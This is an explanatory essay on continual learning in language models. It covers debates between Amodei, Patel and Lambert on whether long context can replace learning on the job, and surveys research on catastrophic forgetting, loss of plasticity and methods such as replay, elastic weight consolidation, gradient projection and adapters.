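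### Broad training and a long context

Amodei's view rests on "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. He argued that clever techniques matter little and that the important factors are the amount of computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, a training goal that leaves room for endless improvement, and numerically stable calculations. He considers this basically the same idea as Sutton's bitter lesson, but unlike Sutton, he expects language models to keep improving.

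His main example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories, and getting better at predicting them didn't help it much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. For instance, given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough regression on figures it had never seen.

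Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course, starting with mathematics contests, then moving to code and then to many other tasks. He responds the same way to Patel's complaint about training models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He says developers want enough variety in the training for the model to cope with skills it wasn't taught, and aren't trying to cover every skill.

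He admits it is puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when no person ever sees that many words. He suggests that pretraining partly substitutes for evolution, since a model starts from random weights and a baby's brain doesn't. In-context learning would then fall somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. The analogy may be right, but it doesn't show how far in-context learning can go.

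Amodei points out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. At one week per million, six months of experience would come to about 26 million tokens, more than the context windows he was describing could hold. He says longer windows are an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer texts, and then fit the intermediate results the model keeps for every token in the chips' memory.

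Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly that range since. That understates the progress, because Gemini 1.5 Pro's window was already much longer. He also objected that people who have tried very long contexts report that models get worse at using them. Amodei replied that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones, but he gave no measurements.

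Amodei thought that broad training and context might be enough, and that they would at least provide most of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", including trillions of dollars in revenue and perhaps all the consequences for safety and national security. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, and said that Anthropic was working on it. He agrees with Sutton and Javed that continual learning would be useful, but they think it is necessary and he thinks it may not be. One of his ideas for solving it is a longer context, which wouldn't involve changing the weights.

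### Lambert's version

AI researcher Nathan Lambert had gone further in 2025 in his newsletter Interconnects, replying to Patel's essay about trying to use language models at work. He called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and predicted that scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. He argued that AI developers don't need to copy human learning, just as aircraft makers no longer try to build a bird.

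In Lambert's view, models seem unable to learn a job mostly because nobody gives them the relevant information. Few people have collected everything they know about their work in a form that a model can read. He estimated that all the writing on Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing model's context window, but he had never tried putting it there. He expected software to get much better at gathering this material in 2026, and in-context learning to feel like rapid adaptation in 2027.

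"Indistinguishable" describes the system's results, which would satisfy the definition of AGI from Tomašev and colleagues but not the stricter test from Hendrycks and colleagues. Lambert also expects the finished system to consist of several language models working together, so his forecast overlaps with the idea of a team of fixed models. He makes an exception for very complex tasks, such as new biological research, where he thinks models must learn the necessary behaviour from scratch in training.

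### Is a codebase a special case?

Patel asked Amodei when an AI would match a video editor who had spent six months on the job learning what Patel and his audience liked. Amodei answered that a model with good control of a computer could look through the old interviews, viewers' reactions and edit history, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Patel objected that models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, and that he couldn't help them improve over time as he could with an employee.

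Amodei then turned to programming. He said that coding agents keep getting better and that he rarely hears the complaint that Claude hasn't spent a year at the company. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage, because a project's code serves as a written memory, and most jobs have nothing like it. Amodei said that Patel was conceding the point, because if a model can read the code and at once know what a new engineer takes six months to learn, then context can replace learning on the job.

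He is right about programming, but this doesn't show that other jobs have such a record or could easily create one. Patel said he didn't know how to think about the question and turned to a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were actually about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. They were now disagreeing about how useful the tools were, which left the question about memory unresolved. When Patel later asked for a date for the video editor, Amodei guessed one to three years, with roughly even odds, and was at least 95% confident of it happening within ten.

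By August 2026, Patel had a stronger objection than his February point that most jobs lack a written record. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he argued that for some skills even a perfect record wouldn't be enough. He returned to his saxophone comparison, saying that even an endless line of beginners could never write notes good enough for the next one to play well at the first attempt.

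An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. For six months, researchers would record everything Patel's video editor sees, including the footage, drafts, Patel's comments and audience figures. A model with fixed weights would then get the whole record as context and edit new episodes in competition with the human editor. If it did as well, Amodei would be right about this job, and only the record would have been missing before.

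If the model did worse, the researchers could train a copy of it on the same record. A clear improvement would support Patel, because both versions would have the same information but only the one with changed weights could use it properly. If the trained copy also failed, the problem might be that models need far more examples than people do, as Sutskever suspects.

### The record of late 2026

General models have achieved a great deal since that interview. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As recently as August, Anthropic had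 announced a partial result by Claude on the same subject and said it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises almost six weeks of work, from 6 October to 16 November, in which later ideas built on earlier ones. A million-token context window could hold only a small part of the 17 million lines, so Claude presumably reread the parts it needed from files. This supports Amodei's claim that a model can use a written record to sustain a very long project.

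But mathematics suits this way of working even better than programming does, because every finished step is written down and Lean can check whether it is correct. The project also relied on a person's memory, since Alpöge chose the ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The evidence from Anthropic's own programming is similar. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and in the February interview he said this had happened at Anthropic. He called it "a very weak criterion", because writing the lines is only part of an engineer's job. He estimated the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

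METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later looked for a broader effect by examining Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

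Faster progress strengthens the case for periodic retraining. If a much better model arrives every few months, it may outperform an older model that has spent those months learning on the job. However, the new model would still lack knowledge specific to the job, so users would have to supply that knowledge again through its context.

Alpöge doesn't mention any change to Claude's weights when he describes how he and Claude found the proof, and neither does Lorica when he summarises METR's findings. The weights may still have changed during some of this work.

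### Months of work and months in a job

These successes show that AI can complete very long tasks when the goal is clear. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by someone at METR, gives further examples from February 2026. Agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), and adapted a huge game to run on another system. The results weren't perfect, but a person working alone would have needed many weeks or months for each.

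However, doing months' worth of work is different from getting better at a job over months. Someone writing a C compiler has a fixed goal, set out in a published specification, and can test the compiler at any time. Patel's video editor has to work out the goal from occasional comments, and that goal changes as the audience does. An agent could therefore write an excellent compiler without ever improving at editing video.

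METR's older tests couldn't reveal this difference because, as Understanding AI pointed out, they used self-contained tasks with easily checked results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

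Those results fit Amodei's main doubt, about tasks where nobody can easily check the answer. He thinks skills from checkable tasks already carry over substantially to these. But poor judgement and an inability to learn on the job are separate faults. A better-trained successor might design useful evaluations on its first day, even though continual learning might not improve a model's designs. To tell which fault matters more, METR would have to give the same model months of feedback and see whether its designs improved.

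### Where the three positions disagree

Supporters of specialists, of a single lifelong learner and of periodic retraining disagree on five points:

1. How much new training damages old abilities, and whether developers can prevent this within one network or only by keeping weights separate.
2. Whether a network that trains for years loses its ability to learn. A lifelong agent can't work unless someone solves this problem, but full retraining avoids it by starting from new random weights.
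3. Whether specialists add up to general ability, or need a general model to direct them.
4. Whether memory outside the weights is enough, or some skills have to go into the weights.
5. Whether updating a system piece by piece costs less than retraining it, once developers have paid for the base model and tested how the updated parts work together.

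## Why new training damages old abilities and the ability to learn

Further training can damage abilities a neural network already has, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If it goes on long enough, it can also make the network worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) lists both, along with unstable training, among the obstacles to updating a model's weights frequently.

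### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Suppose a model takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, where w1 and w2 are its weights. Its loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is ½(prediction − target)². In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the target is 2. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the target is 0.

The weights (1, 1) solve task A, because 1 + 1 = 2. A developer then trains the model on task B alone. The model predicts 1 instead of 0, so training lowers w1. Because x2 is 0 in task B, w2 has no effect on the prediction and stays at 1. Training ends at (0, 1), which solves B. But the prediction for A also depends on w1, so it has fallen from 2 to 1.

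The weights (0, 2) solve both A and B, so the model had enough capacity for both tasks. Training on the two together would find these weights, because the error on A would raise w2 while the error on B lowered w1. Training on B alone produces no error that would change w2.

The same reasoning gives a general estimate of the damage. If a network's weights solve task A and new training changes them by Δw, the loss on A rises by approximately

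½ ΔwᵀHΔw

Here H is the curvature of A's loss, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the solution in different directions. In the example, both rows of H are (1, 1), and Δw is (−1, 0). Multiplying H by Δw gives (−1, −1), and the dot product of that with Δw is 1, so the formula gives a damage of ½. Calculating the loss directly gives the same result, since A's prediction is now 1 and ½(1 − 2)² = ½.

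If training had moved the weights to (0, 2) instead, Δw would have been (−1, 1). H times this is (0, 0), so the damage would have been zero, even though the weights would have moved further. The direction of a change can therefore matter more than its size. A network with billions of weights probably has many harmless directions, but nothing in ordinary training on new material steers the weights along them.

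In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) derive the formula by assuming that training on A has finished, so the slope of the loss is zero at the solution and only its curvature matters. They warn that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad if the weights move far from that solution.

One experiment tested the idea on small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled, first in one way and then in another. Some networks used ordinary settings that favour flat solutions, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. The average forgetting score was 1.6 when these settings were used for both tasks and 19.4 when they were used for neither. It was 4.8 when they were used only for the original task and 12.5 when they were used only for the new one, so how a network first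 learns a task strongly affects how easily it forgets it.

Later work supports the link between sharpness and forgetting in other settings. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) reports that the flatness of the original solution explained 85% of the variation in forgetting when models learned one task after another. Two of the three safety tasks led to unusually sharp solutions, which might explain why models that learned safety before other skills tended to lose more of it. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the formula guarantees nothing once the weights have moved far, but finds that sharper solutions go with more forgetting across networks of different sizes. *PLATE* (2026) uses the same approximation to look for directions in which new training would do little harm.

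The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers and then to add two. After a single round of training on adding two, it could no longer add one correctly. They also ran a network through a human memory experiment in which people learned one list of word pairs and then another that reused the same cue words. When people still remembered about half of the first list, the network gave almost none of it correctly. By 1999, when Robert French reviewed the subject, the usual explanation was that a network stores different things in overlapping sets of weights, as tasks A and B share w1.

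### How much language models forget

Those early networks had learned only a few sums or word pairs. Large language models start with broad knowledge, and developers routinely train them further without such drastic forgetting.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 cases of further training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards. They didn't compare average scores, because learning one president's name doesn't make up for forgetting another's. They also corrected for luck. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions would otherwise seem to forget a quarter of them, since it has a 50% chance of guessing right before the training and a 50% chance of guessing wrong afterwards.

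Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, much milder than many academic experiments had suggested, perhaps because commercial developers choose their data and settings more carefully. When models were taught to follow instructions, they lost the most in culture and general knowledge and often improved in mathematics.

However, the usual tests of knowledge and instruction-following can miss other kinds of damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal or medical material and measured a wide range of abilities and habits. After legal training, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a general knowledge test and 0.7% higher at following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

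### Whether bigger models forget less

Controlled experiments with small models suggest that size helps. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text. When a model sees none of its old data again, their formula for the rise in its loss on that data contains the term

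A · D^β / N^α

where D is the amount of new data, N is the number of weights, and A, α and β depend on the kind of text. For scientific papers, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. This means that a model ten times larger has a forgetting term about 5.5 times smaller, while ten times more new data doubles it.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, attribute forgetting to a lack of spare capacity. They trained two models with 6 million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on about 17,000, and then taught both Spanish while penalising changes to what they had already learned. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one had little capacity left, so any improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Among models that had reached the same loss in pretraining, larger ones forgot less.

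Developers often train small models for a very long time because small models are cheap to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a drawback in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. A version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after both were trained to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was more than 2% worse on several standard tests. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers also added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had been pretrained, so longer pretraining seems to make the weights more fragile.

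The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, although their models came from three families that also differ in other ways. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and reports that all three lost earlier abilities in roughly the same proportion to their gains on the new task. Harmon and colleagues found slightly less forgetting in larger models, but cite an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting worsened with size. Developers therefore can't rely on size alone to protect a model from forgetting.

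### The stability–plasticity trade-off

A network needs plasticity to learn new things and stability to keep what it has already learned. Researchers often treat these as competing goals and call the conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma.

In the two-weight example, a developer could limit the damage to task A by stopping the training on B halfway, at (0.5, 1). The model would then predict 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so both answers would be wrong by 0.5. The weights (0, 2) give the right answer for both tasks, so the conflict comes from the training method rather than the model.

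A smaller model with only one weight, w, that predicted w·(x1 + x2) could not be trained by any method to do both tasks, because task A requires w to be 1 and task B requires it to be 0. Marek and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, arguing that learning need not cause forgetting if a model has spare capacity and its training includes something that preserves the old behaviour.

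Thede and colleagues were more pessimistic, because methods that kept the whole model close to its original state reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the new learning. This doesn't contradict Marek and colleagues, because holding every weight near its old value is like stopping at (0.5, 1) and doesn't help find a solution like (0, 2).

### Whether forgotten knowledge is erased or hidden

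When a model stops answering a question correctly, the knowledge may still be in its weights. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. After brief retraining on half of the old material, its accuracy also recovered on the facts in the other half, so those facts must have survived.

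*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers trained a small language model on invented biographies containing facts such as each person's home town. People in group A came from one half of a list of towns, and those in group B from the other. The researchers then trained the model on biographies of new people, all from towns in B's half, without repeating any of the old biographies.

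Recall of group A's towns collapsed almost immediately. It partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, even though the model never saw group A again. It then declined slowly and did not recover again.

At the start of the new training, the model can quickly reduce its errors by favouring every town in B's half, no matter who the question is about. This shifts its internal representations of all the people in the same direction. The model becomes less likely to choose towns in A's half, but its representations still distinguish the people in group A from one another. When the researchers subtracted the common shift, the collapse disappeared.

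The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in most modern networks that keeps the overall size of the internal signals fixed. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift leaves less room for information about individuals. Once the model has learned each new person's town separately, training reduces the shift because it takes up that room. Meanwhile, small changes that affect each fact differently keep building up and cause the slow, permanent loss.

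The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights. When they taught it random facts about invented people, its old knowledge collapsed and recovered in the same way. When they taught it who makes various real products, the old knowledge didn't come back during training, but removing a single direction from the change to each set of weights restored most of it. Palit and colleagues suspect the shift stayed because it remained useful, since the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer. If so, the patterns that help a model learn new facts quickly can also keep old ones hidden. But the researchers tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

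A little retraining may restore knowledge that is hidden rather than erased, but until then the user gets wrong answers. A system updated hundreds of times would also risk slow erosion with each update, even if it recovered from every sudden collapse.

### Loss of plasticity

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, stresses that continual learning requires a network both to avoid forgetting and to keep learning new things well.

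*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, tested this by giving image-recognition networks a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The researchers could make about half a million pairs from 1,000 kinds of object. For each pair, a network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then took a test on 200 others. The researchers did not count its performance on earlier pairs.

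The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a much simpler linear network, and some did worse. The researchers ran each setting 30 times, and the decline appeared with many network designs and training settings.

In another test, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept training on all the old images, so forgetting couldn't explain a poor result. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from random weights on the same images. The older network had an advantage at first, but lost it after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. This is direct evidence that full retraining can work better than continued training, even on the same data.

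The problem was worst for a simulated robot ant learning to walk by reinforcement learning. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and the ant adapted less well each time. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt.

Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input. In some common designs, a unit whose output is always zero gets no corrections during training, so it tends to stay at zero. Other units had become nearly identical. The remaining weights had often grown large, which makes them slow to change relative to their size.

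Some standard techniques, including dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse, although dropout was one of the settings that reduced forgetting for Mirzadeh and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and tests, but their results suggest that reducing one problem can make the other worse.

### How continual backpropagation works

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, trains a network as usual but also keeps replacing a few of its least useful units with new ones.

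To measure how useful a unit is, the algorithm multiplies the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights. If a unit's output is 0.5 and its outgoing weights are 0.2 and −0.4, its contribution is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. The algorithm then updates a running average:

new usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × current contribution

If the unit's average was 0.1, it rises to 0.102. A unit therefore has to be unimportant for a long time before the algorithm can replace it.

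When the algorithm replaces a unit, it gives the new unit random incoming weights, as at the start of training. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit can't immediately disturb what the network has learned. But a unit with zero outgoing weights also has zero measured usefulness, so the algorithm would replace it again straight away. To prevent this, the algorithm exempts new units from replacement for a set number of updates.

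Continual backpropagation replaces units very slowly. In the test with 100 kinds of object, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 steps (a fraction of 0.00001 per step), which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. The robot ant also kept improving with continual backpropagation, but the researchers had to add a small penalty on large weights to make the results less sensitive to the settings. In the test with pairs of objects, the penalty alone kept the network learning, but continual backpropagation did better.

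The experiments show that neural networks don't inevitably lose their ability to learn. But the experiments used small networks, because the researchers couldn't afford a similar study on large language models.

### Plasticity loss in language models

Two years later, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) studied language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, before starting again with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it improved. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

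All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights kept improving until the seventh. The effect was small enough for differences between the eight languages to obscure it. Still, the onset was fairly predictable from the number of weights P:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model can train on before it begins to decline. For a billion weights the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion weights it gives about 9 trillion. Both figures are consistent with Springer and colleagues' results on overtrained models, although that study measured something slightly different.

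Because the exponent is below 1, a model with twice as many weights can train on less than twice as much text before it declines. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. The delay might be very long for the largest models. For Kimi K2.5, the formula gives about 560 trillion tokens if all 1.04 trillion weights count, and about 32 trillion if only the 32 billion weights active at a time count. A model that keeps training for years could reach the lower number. Neither number is reliable, because the largest model in the study was about 100 times smaller than the active part of Kimi.

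The decline also appeared in models that trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so it doesn't require sudden changes of subject. But it was slower with the mixture, most clearly in a model with 27 million weights. It took 475 billion tokens of the mixture for that model to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been in its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

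The researchers couldn't find a single cause for the loss of plasticity. In a model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But a model with 12 million weights, among the worst affected, kept getting worse at a stage when its share of dormant units wasn't rising. Large weights and faulty attention (the mechanism that selects relevant earlier text) didn't consistently accompany the decline either. Sutton and Javed's plan relies partly on continual backpropagation, which replaces little-used units. That may not be enough if language models also lose plasticity for other reasons, and the study didn't test whether it helps.

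### When old knowledge becomes a burden

So far, the aim has been to keep old abilities while learning new ones. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) question whether a learner should always try to keep everything.

They compare two extreme learners. The joint learner keeps training on every task it has seen. The fresh learner resets to random weights whenever the task changes and trains only on the new one. Both use the same amount of computation per step and are scored by their average error on the current task.

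The joint learner usually starts a new task with an advantage, because some of what it knows is relevant. But if old and new tasks conflict, it has to settle on a compromise, which leaves it with a higher error however long it trains. The fresh learner starts badly and eventually overtakes it. The number of steps at which the two break even is the critical task duration:

critical duration = extra cost of starting afresh ÷ lasting penalty of the compromise

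Suppose the target for task A in the two-weight example changes from 2 to 3. A joint learner that gives equal weight to the old and new targets will settle on 2.5, so its loss on the new task will be ½(0.5)² = 0.125 at every step. A fresh learner will reach zero loss. If starting afresh adds 25 units to its total loss, their total losses will be equal after 25 ÷ 0.125 = 200 steps. Joint learning is therefore better if the new target lasts for 100 steps and worse if it lasts for 1,000. With the original tasks A and B, joint learning would add no loss, however long the tasks lasted, because (0, 2) solves both.

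The researchers tested both learners on three series of real tasks. In the first, ten kinds of photograph changed gradually between 2004 and 2014. The joint learner averaged 68% accuracy and the fresh learner 47% when each task lasted 3,000 steps. With 12,000 steps per task, the gap narrowed from about 22 percentage points to 10. The fresh learner did better on the other two series. It scored 47% to the joint learner's 43% on five unrelated image collections, and succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 27%, on robot-arm tasks.

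These results fit the theory, but none of the three series showed the crossover. The joint learner was still ahead on the photographs at the longest duration, and it was already behind on the other two series at the shortest duration.

How quickly past learning becomes a hindrance also depends on how the world changes. For simple quadratic losses, Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that the lasting penalty grows with the square of the distance the tasks have moved. Ten times as many tasks therefore lead to a hundred times the penalty if the tasks drift steadily in one direction, but the penalty stays limited if they remain within a limited range. If the world is much too complex for an agent to model fully, as the big world hypothesis holds, the agent might therefore do better to forget some things on purpose.

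The score counts only the current task, and the researchers accept that keeping everything is still the right standard where memory matters for other reasons. A robot that moves from a house of ferns to a house of cacti may do better for now if it forgets about ferns, but it will need that knowledge if it moves back. A developer could avoid this compromise by storing the fern specialist and training another for cacti, provided the system could detect when to switch. A single model could instead give more weight to recent experience. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested a learner that trained only on a window of recent tasks, and it beat both extremes when the tasks drifted at a controlled rate.

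## How far current methods prevent forgetting

*Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) sorts the many methods for limiting forgetting into three families: replay, regularisation (which penalises changes that could damage old abilities) and changes to the network's architecture. Several newer methods for language models don't fit neatly into these families, because they change what the model learns from.

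### Replay

Replay, the simplest remedy, trains the model on old tasks along with new ones, so errors on both affect each training step. In the two-weight example, the model starts at (1, 1), the solution to task A, and now trains on A and B together.

Suppose the step size is 0.5. At first A's prediction is right and B's is too high by 1, so w1 falls to 0.5. A's prediction is now too low by 0.5 and B's is still too high by 0.5. The two errors cancel out for w1, which stays at 0.5, but only A's error affects w2, which rises to 1.25. Further steps move the weights towards (0, 2), which solves both tasks.

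Replay often works well in practice. *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (2025) reports that many complex methods take longer to train and need more memory than plain replay, yet barely beat it when a classifier has to keep learning new categories. But even when old examples were plentiful, networks trained with replay became biased towards earlier tasks and adapted less easily to new ones, although they forgot less.

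The amount of material to replay also grows as the model learns more. If a developer always devotes half of the training to replay and divides it equally among past updates, each update's share falls to 0.5% of the training after 100 updates. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that modern language models are trained in several rounds, so a developer has to preserve both the knowledge from pretraining and the habits from post-training.

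Someone who downloads a model may not have its original training data. In *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning*, Xia, Tong and colleagues create a substitute by searching for artificial inputs on which the updated model differs most from a frozen copy of the original. They then train the updated model to match the copy on those inputs. This method balanced learning and forgetting better than the alternatives they tried, but they tested it on only two fine-tuning datasets.

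### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a regularisation method from 2017, doesn't need old examples during the new training. After the model has learned task A, the developer estimates how important each weight is to A. Training on B then minimises

loss on B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is a weight's value after task A, Fᵢ is its importance and λ is the strength of the penalty. The importance comes from the Fisher information matrix, which in the two-weight example equals the curvature matrix H. EWC normally uses only the diagonal of this matrix. Both diagonal entries are 1 here, so both weights count as equally important.

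With λ = 1, the quantity to minimise is

½w1² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

It is smallest at (0.5, 1), where both answers are wrong by 0.5, the same compromise as stopping training on B halfway. A different λ only shifts error from one task to the other. With λ = 3, for example, w1 ends at 0.75, which leaves an error of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B.

EWC does not reach the better solution because the diagonal treats each weight separately. Lowering w1 leaves A's loss unchanged if w2 rises by the same amount, but only the off-diagonal entries contain that information. A penalty that used the whole matrix would equal A's loss, ½(w1 + w2 − 2)², and training would reach (0, 2). But for a network with a billion weights, the whole matrix would have a billion billion entries, far too many to store.

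Le and Venkatesh (2026), in *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory*, tested EWC on six language models with up to 8 billion weights, training each on a series of question-answering datasets. The final accuracy, averaged over the datasets and models, was 61.7% with EWC, compared with 61.2% both for replay and for simply training the same adapter on one dataset after another. Results varied by more than a percentage point between runs, so neither EWC nor replay clearly helped. However, Le and Venkatesh were comparing these methods with their own, and may have had less reason to find the best settings for them.

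### Gradient projection

Gradient projection removes harmful changes from each training step instead of penalising them. In the two-weight example, A's prediction depends only on w1 + w2, so it stays the same if one weight falls by as much as the other rises.

With a step size of 1, the first step of ordinary training on B would be (−1, 0). Projection removes the part that would change A's prediction and leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The weights move to (0.5, 1.5), then to (0.25, 1.75), and approach (0, 2), while A's prediction stays at 2.

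However, each task that projection protects leaves fewer directions in which the weights can move. Suppose a task C has the input (0, 1) and the target 3. Protecting the correct answers on A and B fixes both weights, so the model can't learn C and keeps predicting 2, an error of 1. No pair of weights solves all three tasks, but replay would find the compromise (−1/3, 8/3), where every answer is off by 1/3.

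A large network has far more directions, but Le and Venkatesh warn that the constraints build up over a long series of tasks and gradually leave less room for learning. They tested O-LoRA, a related method that keeps the changes for each new task at right angles to earlier ones. It averaged 61.9%, but results varied widely. O-LoRA raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 64.5% to 72.4%, but lowered that of the much smaller Flan-T5-Base from 61.3% to 54.2%. Too little room for learning might explain the smaller model's drop, but not why O-LoRA also failed to improve an 8-billion-weight Qwen model.

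### Adapters

LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses

W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. At rank 16, B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192, so the developer trains 262,144 new weights, about 0.4% of the number in W.

Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is in use, it can affect the model's responses to any kind of input, so one trained on tax law might change how the model writes poetry. Training the same adapter on a second subject can also damage what it learned about the first. A developer can avoid this by training a separate adapter for each subject, but the system then has to select the right one, as do networks that grow by adding experts.

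An adapter's small size also limits what it can learn. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biderman and others, which found that LoRA forgets less than training all the weights but also learns less. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for changing a few recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

Le and Venkatesh try to reduce interference within a single adapter. Their method, ProCL, divides the adapter into slots and learns which mixture of slots to use for each batch of training material, so similar material tends to change the same slots. After training, ProCL leaves an ordinary adapter that needs no extra computation to run. ProCL averaged 69.1%, the best result in their comparison. It beat training a single adapter on each dataset in turn by 20 percentage points for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, but by only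 about 1.5 points for the two Flan-T5 models.

### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues divide the weights much more finely. In their model, which has 1.3 billion weights, a memory layer with a million slots replaces one of the usual layers. For each token, the layer runs four parallel searches, each finding the 32 slots that best match the input, and combines the contents of those slots.

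A new fact might seem to need changes only to the slots it uses. But some of those slots also do general work, such as helping with grammar, and changing them still caused catastrophic forgetting. The researchers therefore rank the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most distinctive of a document:

score = share of this batch's lookups × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

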